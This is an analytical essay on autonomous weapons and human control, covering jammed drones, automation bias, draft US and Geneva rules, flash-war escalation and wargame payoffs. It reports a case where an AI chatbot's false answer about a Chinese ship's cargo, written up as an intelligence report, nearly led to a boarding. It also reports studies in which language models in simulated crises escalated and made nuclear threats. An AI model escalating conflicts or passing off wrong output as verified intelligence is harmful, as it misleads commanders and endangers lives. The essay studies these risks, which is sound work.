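The drone's designers have to decide whether it will attack unless someone recalls it or turn back unless someone renews its permission. An enemy who jams the link can prevent the recall in the first design and the attack in the second. If six drones in ten lose their links, requiring renewed permission prevents six attacks in ten. That loss seems hard to justify when the target is an oil refinery, which will be in the same place in three hours. Requiring renewal makes much more sense for a convoy on a road that refugees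 also use.

ARI favours tighter human control but regards lost communications as the strongest case for autonomy. It also considers this the most dangerous case, because nobody can call off a mistaken attack, and concludes that the arguments for and against autonomy rest on the same facts. It quotes Scharre's observation that for many uses a person could still authorize targets without much delay, since homing missiles already steer themselves. That is persuasive when somebody has found the target before launch. But when a drone is sent to look for launchers that nobody has located, people control only the size of the search area, the time limit and the target description.

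### Does the supervisor add anything?

Supporters of full autonomy object that a supervisor who can't react in time adds nothing. Supervision also has drawbacks unrelated to reaction time, since a radio link can reveal a drone's position and an army short of soldiers could use the operator elsewhere.

Critics of autonomous weapons agree that such a supervisor adds little, but they conclude that the weapon needs more human control. ARI calls supervision under combat conditions rubber-stamping. It draws on *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defences by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, which argues that decades of automation have made it normal for crews to approve what a computer proposes. Bode and Watts want operators to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output, but someone with five seconds and one symbol on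 a screen has little chance of doing all three.

Both objections are strong against relying on a supervisor to stop the weapon in its last seconds, but much weaker against limits on area, time and target, which still hold when nobody is watching. Even if a navy's supervisor is nearly useless once the gun opens fire, the navy could still claim real control over where, when and at what the gun fires.

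But advance control can also become a formality. An officer who signs the same firing rules every morning may read them no more carefully than a tired operator reads a screen. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was using criteria that people had set in advance and made too broad.

Adding a human step after the Tornado accident didn't solve the problem. According to ARI, the Army responded by keeping launchers on standby so that the system could not engage unless a person deliberately acted. In the next fatal accident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready without realizing what that would do. This kind of safeguard depends on the crew knowing how the machine will behave, and a few hours on a simulator might have helped more than the added step.

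### Automation bias and rushed approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. The best measurements come from outside the military. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of software that advises doctors, who are trained to check and usually have more than a few seconds to do so. They found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no software.

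Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later ran an experiment closer to air defence, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an adviser. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching errors. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is suggestive at most.

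ARI cites research by the engineer Mary Cummings for the claim that the bias grows as time runs short. Its example is the Tornado case, in which it says the operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry said the operator's crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the case is better evidence about training than about time.

People can also miss a warning that is in plain view. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military overlooked a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A law requiring human approval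 will achieve little if few people know how to check a target.

### The Chinese ship

An error can get past several people who all have time to catch it, as happened during the 2026 war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship.

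An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public sources and classified intercepts, and its answer about what the ship was carrying was wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this answer up in the usual format of an intelligence report. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like conventional intelligence. According to CNN's account, passages of which are reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed troops were already getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked into how the analyst had produced the report and called off the operation.

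CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and only two of them described the preparations to board. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though a boarding might have ended in an apology instead. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately reply to The Straits Times, which published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

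If the account is accurate, there was a human in the loop throughout, and most of the people involved passed the error along. Ten officers who approve an operation after reading the same report provide only one check. Going back to the underlying intelligence caught the error, and there was time to do so because a cargo ship at 15 knots covers only 28 kilometres in an hour.

Supporters of machine speed can fairly reply that nobody has proposed automating ship boardings, and that a person chose to trust the chatbot. But software that picked targets from the military's own databases would have taken in the same false report, and it might not have flagged the format either. CNN also found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. A common rule that every report must identify the parts AI wrote would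 take an analyst a few seconds to follow and would show the next reader which parts to check.

### Would five seconds be too slow?

None of the main rules now under discussion in Washington or Geneva would require a person to approve every defensive shot. ARI's proposal, which comes closest to regulating individual shots, would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress, and the law would exclude time-critical defensive systems.

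The examples from earlier engagements show why the exclusion is necessary.

| Engagement | Time left for a person | Effect of a five-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Trophy against a rocket fired from 100 m | None | The rocket hits first |
| Ship's gun against a missile a mile away | None | The missile hits at about the moment the wait ends |
| Ship's interceptor against the faster sea-skimmer | 8 s | 3 s to spare |
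| Ship's interceptor against the slower sea-skimmer | 60 s | 55 s to spare |
| Interceptor in orbit against a rising rocket | Seconds, within a 90 s window | About 12% more interceptors for the same coverage |
| Small attack drone one kilometre from its target, with a working link | 36 s | The drone flies another 140 m |

With the exclusion, the rule would not restrict the gun or Trophy and would barely hinder the linked drone. It is less clear what else the exclusion covers. A battery facing slow propeller drones may have minutes to respond, so its owners might have to argue that it is time-critical. They might instead argue that shooting down a drone with nobody aboard isn't a lethal attack.

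For a drone without a link, the rule's effect depends on whether the drone may attack if nobody answers within the five-second window. ARI describes the five seconds as a chance to intervene, which suggests that it may. A jammed drone would then wait five seconds for no purpose and attack. But ARI also describes the rule as making weapons semi-autonomous by default, which suggests that somebody has to approve. In that case, the drone could not attack unless a commander had granted a waiver or somebody had chosen its target before launch. Congress would have to specify which reading applies.

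Large numbers of drones cause a similar difficulty. If one operator had a separate five-second window for each of a hundred drones, one after another, the waits would take more than eight minutes. If all the windows ran at once, they would take five seconds, but the operator would have only a twentieth of a second for each drone, so a minimum wait does not ensure that anyone looks at the target.

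ARI calls five seconds a conservative minimum. It argues that people form almost no picture of a situation in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. One of its two sources is a driving experiment by Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017), in which 34 people watched clips of traffic and then placed the cars on a map. The accuracy of their placements stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20. An operator deciding whether a track is an airliner or a missile needs to judge speed, so five seconds may be too short even on ARI's own evidence. A five-second minimum probably wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had much longer than that, according to the British inquiry.

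ARI accepts that time alone is not enough. It also proposes that suppliers certify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Certification could delay a purchase by months, but it wouldn't affect how quickly the weapon could fire. It probably offers more protection than the other proposal, because a commander could learn from the document where a drone should never fly.

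### The Senate text

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require human operators to supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene or end an attack. The weapons would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control, enough data for the people monitoring them, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. These requirements don't include human approval of each shot or a minimum wait. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only absolute ban is on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

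Complying would not slow the ship's gun, since a crew already watches it and can order it to hold fire. It would be harder with the jammed drone, because the drone can't send monitoring data, nobody can intervene, and it destroys its own records when it hits the target. The Pentagon could comply by keeping the mission file at the base and treating a timer that ends the search as a way to terminate the attack. If a court or a future secretary decided that supervision requires a live link, the text would forbid attacks by jammed drones. Given the committee's enthusiasm for autonomy, the looser interpretation seems more likely.

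The text would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That could be its most useful provision, because people could count the mistakes that supervisors prevented and see how much supervision achieves. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

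Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats, wrote most of the language, and the Republican majority accepted it. The language also draws on Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026), and *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) went onto the Senate's calendar on 15 June. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The two chambers have to agree on a single bill, so the provisions on autonomy could still be changed or dropped.

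Congress has already made it harder to drop human control quietly. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026), last year's defence act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waives the requirements of Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and it must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. An earlier act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These reports come after the decision, so they can't delay a weapon that a commander urgently needs.

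### What Geneva agreed

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without any rule that could slow a weapon. Countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

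Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes how the wording weakened during the last night. A "protocol", which would have been a treaty, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2am, the draft still provided for countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by 3:30. Løvold also blames the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

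The convention's members have not decided whether the instrument will restrict drones that hunt for targets without a communications link. Campaigners want firm limits on such weapons, while the United States and Russia want more freedom to develop them. The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block what the others draft.

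## What happens if both sides fight at machine speed?

The argument gives militaries a reason to stop waiting for human approval. Critics object that copying an autonomous adversary in this way could win an engagement and still start or widen a war that neither government wanted. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warns that fighting at machine speed can help a country win a conflict faster but can also make it lose faster.

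### How an exchange could grow

In a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, two fleets are close together with drones in the air, and both have allowed their computers to return fire. One of fleet A's drones loses satellite navigation and drifts towards a ship in fleet B, low and fast enough to satisfy the ship's firing rule. The ship's gun shoots it down. Fleet A's software registers a drone lost to gunfire and sends two more to attack the gun, as its rules allow. Fleet B now has a ship under attack, so its rules allow it to fire at the vessel that launched the drones.

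A battle has begun before officers understand what is happening. The only malfunction was in one drone's navigation, and every weapon followed its rules. Fleet A's records show an unprovoked shootdown and fleet B's show an attack on a ship, so each government can sincerely blame the other.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a similar danger between swarms. Software that must react within a split second might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and counterattack. They argue that nobody can test such an encounter beforehand. Each side can test only its own software because it doesn't have a copy of the enemy's.

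A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose fleet A fires on average *a* shots for each shot it receives, and fleet B fires *b*. After both have replied, one shot has become *a* × *b* shots, so the exchange grows if

*a* × *b* > 1.

An exchange of fire can grow even when one fleet fires only one shot for every two it receives, a ratio that would look restrained in any test. If its opponent fires three for every one, each round of replies multiplies the number of shots by 1.5. If both sides fire two for one and each reply takes two seconds, a single shot leads to a total of 255 within 14 seconds. Scharre argued in 2016 that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it could do before a person regains control. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to understand this battle would regain control after those 255 shots had been fired.

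If the firing rules allow an exchange to grow, speed determines how many rounds of it take place before anyone can intervene. Two ships with guns that fire only at incoming missiles can't get into such an exchange, because neither gun's fire would trigger the other. The danger comes from rules that allow fire at whoever is shooting. Drones add to the danger because the side that shoots one down sees this as defense, while the other side may count it as an attack.

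Distance can also help. If the fleets are 30 kilometres apart, a missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 100 seconds to arrive, so software that waits for a hit before firing back replies 100 seconds after the shot. Most of that delay disappears if the software replies as soon as it detects a launch.

### The flash crash, and where the comparison fails

Something similar has happened in commerce. Altmann and Sauer cite a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the daily prices, worked out that one seller's software charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other's charged 1.270589 times the first's. Neither rule looks dangerous alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% in each cycle. The increase took weeks, one of the sellers eventually stepped in, and nobody bought the book.

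*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports that on 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US stocks lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes, then recovered in under an hour. According to US regulators, one fund was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts through a program that was set to keep pace with trading volume and ignore the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. That increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

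This was the "flash crash". Scharre argues in *Army of None* (2018) that opposing weapons could cause a "flash war" in the same way, and Altmann and Sauer make the same comparison. They also explain its main weakness, which is that states at war have no authority above them to enforce a pause. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading for everyone, because an authority above the traders can enforce them. In 2010 an exchange in Chicago paused the futures contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

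Damage is also easier to repair in a market than in a war. The exchanges cancelled thousands of the trades made at absurd prices, but a missile hit can't be undone. Investors can make money by buying shares that have become too cheap, which pushes the price back up, whereas a fleet that stops firing first may lose ships.

In other ways the comparison with automated trading overstates the risk of runaway escalation. Unlike trading programs, which are meant to trade all day, weapons are not meant to fire in peacetime. A swarm also runs out of drones, and the exchange can spread only to forces that have switched on automatic return fire. The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which Keating calls probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both used AI-augmented weapons, ended in a ceasefire. That is mildly reassuring, although neither side is known to have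 let large swarms return fire automatically.

Altmann and Sauer recall false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, caused by sunlight on clouds and by a training tape loaded by mistake. Officers had between 10 and 30 minutes before the supposed missiles would arrive, and used the time to check the warnings. Altmann and Sauer conclude that when stability is under threat, "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing."

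### Attacking first, and winning too fast

A machine-speed war could also begin on purpose. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to make a surprise attack more tempting, because they are cheap, risk none of the attacker's troops and are hard to stop when they arrive from many directions. They concede that none of these advantages would be decisive alone. They worry more that a swarm could damage the antennas and sensors that serve nuclear forces, and the defender could not rule out such a plan even if the attacker had none.

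A fast war may push governments toward using nuclear weapons even without an accident. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that a government that expects to lose a conventional war quickly might plan to launch its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or let local commanders launch them. James Acton, the nuclear policy expert whose study of gliders appears above, told Keating that a rapid American victory in a war over Taiwan could push China to use nuclear weapons right away. This complicates Kendall's argument, because winning the conventional war quickly could increase the risk of nuclear war.

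Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt these fears. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat. Militaries want control over their most destructive weapons, and faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. He expects states to take fewer risks with automation if they are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, and thinks North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to take them. He thinks there is too little evidence to settle the question.

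### What the wargames add

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to examine how autonomous systems might change a conventional conflict. Players chose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some gave them more to signal resolve, much as a government might mobilize troops. The systems' speed then led to escalation that nobody had intended. Signaling this way was itself dangerous, because giving the machines more freedom also made them harder to stop.

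RAND called the study exploratory and recommended further games. In such games, people imagine how future weapons would behave instead of running real control software. The games can reveal a path to escalation that planners had missed, but not how likely it is. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempt to de-escalate. A captain might understand why an enemy ship has turned away, but a firing rule accounts for the turn only if someone wrote it to do so.

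Keating took part in a newer game, run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. A group of congressional staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. They chose to switch on an AI system that coordinated their ships' defences and had been 95% accurate in tests, but required a human order before it fired. The system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship anyway and killed people aboard. American politicians demanded a response, and the crisis came close to war.

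The malfunction was part of the script, so the game doesn't measure how often such systems fail. Only one automatic system fired, and people then escalated the crisis. Perhaps the most useful result is that every group kept the human-in-the-loop setting, however dangerous the crisis became. The players weren't under real attack, but their caution counts against the assumption that a crisis will force leaders to take humans out of the loop.

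Researchers have also replaced the players with language models, the technology behind chatbots. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a 2025 study with similar results for twelve newer models. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the five models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), from King's College London, put later models in simulated nuclear crises. Keating reports that these models were extremely likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons.

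These results provide little evidence about how two fleets would exchange fire. *AI Arms and Influence* used fictional states and victory conditions borrowed from game theory, and it notes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. Keating reports that other researchers have obtained less aggressive choices by changing the instructions. An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames need calibrated AI players before their results can be more than anecdotes. The studies are more relevant to the advice a model might give a commander than to a gun that follows a firing rule.

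### A blockade that nobody could call off

Supporters of automation can argue that the danger is a reason to automate. If an automatic force will certainly fire back, an adversary has a strong incentive not to provoke it.

Michael C. Horowitz examined this possibility in a 2019 paper, *When Speed Kills*. According to a summary of his talk from GovAI, a British research institute, he used military history to study how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. His best-known example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Navy blockaded Cuba to stop Soviet weapons from arriving. He imagines that President Kennedy had autonomous ships programmed to fire at any Soviet ship that tried to run the blockade.

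Soviet leaders might have doubted that Kennedy would risk nuclear war over a freighter. If the ships would fire without waiting for his order, those doubts would no longer matter, and only Moscow could prevent a clash. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

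Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could not have seen the ships' software, so he would have had to believe both that the ships would fire and that Kennedy could not stop them. Showing him the code might have convinced him, but it might also have shown him how to defeat the ships. Because any president would want a hidden off switch, Khrushchev would probably have suspected there was one. Horowitz stresses how much militaries value control over decisions in a crisis.

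Kennedy used that control well on 25 October, when the Navy let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, pass without boarding it, which gave Khrushchev more time to decide what to do. Ships programmed to stop every ship would have fired at the tanker. The programmers could have exempted tankers if they had thought of it, but each exemption that Moscow learned about would have weakened the threat.

The nearest real system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain that if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official. So a person still made the final decision. Moscow kept the system secret, which suited its purpose of guaranteeing retaliation but meant it could not frighten anyone in advance.

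In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and warned NATO not to help. Some read an ambiguous threat. Others read an explicit nuclear threat, which Russia would carry out either by ordinary means or through an automated system. Respondents found explicit threats more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them.

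The evidence for automation itself was weaker. All three samples gave some sign that automating an explicit threat made it more credible or effective, but the results were somewhat inconsistent. Compared with an ambiguous threat, automation also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and support higher military spending, which is a drawback for Russia. A real government would investigate whether the system existed and whether Moscow could switch it off. The experiment concerned nuclear weapons, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest only that it may hold lessons for conventional ones.

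RAND's game, by contrast, suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that a government would find the deaths of its sailors much harder to ignore than the loss of a robot. Kennedy's imaginary ships would have been more credible because of their software, though having no crew might have reduced that credibility.

### A two-player illustration

Whether a country should match an autonomous adversary depends on how the military advantage compares with the risk of an accidental war. In the following example, which uses invented payoffs, two countries each decide whether to keep or remove human approval. Higher numbers are better, and each pair gives country A's result first.

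| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A removes approval | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by removing approval whatever B does. If B keeps approval, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B removes it, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same reasoning applies to B, so both remove approval and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

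Now subtract 2 from both countries' results whenever at least one of them has removed approval, to represent the risk of accidental war.

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A removes approval | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by keeping approval if B keeps it (3 rather than 2), but still does better by removing it if B removes it (0 rather than −1). Each country does best by copying the other, so they could settle on both keeping approval or both removing it, and neither would then gain by changing alone.

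Beliefs decide which of these happens. If A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will remove approval, keeping it gives A an average of 3 − 4*q*, and removing it gives 2 − 2*q*. Keeping approval is better if *q* is below 50%. The threshold depends on the risk. If the accident cost is *c* instead of 2, it becomes

(*c* − 1) / *c*,

so a cost of 5 would justify keeping approval until *q* reached 80%, and a cost of 1 or less would never justify it.

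The example also assumes that one automatic force is as dangerous as two. But the exchange between the fleets requires both sides to return fire automatically, and Altmann and Sauer say their escalation mechanism would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons. If the danger arises only when both sides automate, the payoffs change and the example becomes a different game.

| Accident cost | Best choice if the rival keeps approval | Best choice if the rival removes it |
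|---|---|---|
| None | Remove | Remove |
| 2 if either side has removed approval | Keep | Remove |
| 2 only if both have | Remove | Keep |
| 2 if one has, 4 if both have | Keep | Keep |

When the danger arises only if both countries remove human approval, they are playing chicken. Each wants to automate while the other holds back, so Kennedy's unstoppable ships would make sense if Khrushchev believed they were unstoppable. In the last case, a country should keep approval even against a fully autonomous rival, because matching it would add more danger than advantage. Someone can therefore accept that a slower force is at a disadvantage and still deny that it should speed up.

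### What this means for claims about China

People who say that the United States must remove approval because China will do so usually ignore the risk of accidental war. If that risk is negligible, the first game applies, and removing approval is better whatever China does, so evidence about Chinese intentions is irrelevant to the decision. That evidence matters when accidents would be harmful enough that each side would rather keep approval if it could trust the other to do the same.

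In that game, an exaggerated claim about China can become true if American officials act on it. Suppose both governments would prefer to keep approval, but American officials raise their estimate of *q* from 40% to 60% because of a few essays. They remove approval, Chinese planners respond by removing theirs, and the estimate looks correct. Both countries get 0 instead of 3. Mirror-imaging makes this more likely, since each side mistakes the other's worries for plans. Underestimating *q* is also risky, because a country that keeps approval alone gets −1.

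Promises should change *q* only a little. Even a country that intends to remove approval has a reason to promise restraint, because it gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival keeps approval.

But a country loses less by wrongly trusting its rival if its fleet keeps approval and can switch to automatic fire soon after discovering that the rival has done so. Raising the −1 to −0.2 would move the threshold from 50% to 83%. However, the switch has to come before the rival's first attack, and Chinese planners who see the hardware may assume that automatic fire is already on.

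The example also treats human approval as a single choice, but a navy can automate its missile defences and still require approval for everything else. That gives it much of the protection that speed can offer, with little of the danger, because shooting down a missile doesn't draw return fire.

### Building a trading halt for enemies

To limit accidents, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give countries a forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they deploy. If Chinese officers knew that a certain American drone returns to its ship when it loses navigation, they might write a rule that gives it a few more seconds to turn back. But they would also learn that they could force the drone to return by disrupting its navigation.

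Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to keep swarms apart or forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons, but they thought states would refuse to give up that much military capability. They preferred a ban on autonomous weapons. Inspectors could not verify such a ban by looking at the hardware, since a weapon may need only a change of setting to become autonomous. They therefore suggested sealed recorders that store the data passing between a weapon and its operators. Investigators could examine the records if one state accused another of breaking the ban. This might deter cheating, but it would not stop an exchange that lasts 14 seconds.

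A navy can partly halt an automatic exchange of fire without anyone's agreement by limiting its own return fire. Suppose fleet A's software may fire ten shots at enemy vessels and then needs an officer's approval to fire more. If the opponent fires three shots for every one it receives, it would fire at most 30 in reply, and the automatic exchange would end there. If the attack is real, fleet A may lose a ship while the officer decides. Its guns could still shoot down missiles in the meantime, because the limit would apply only to shots at enemy vessels.
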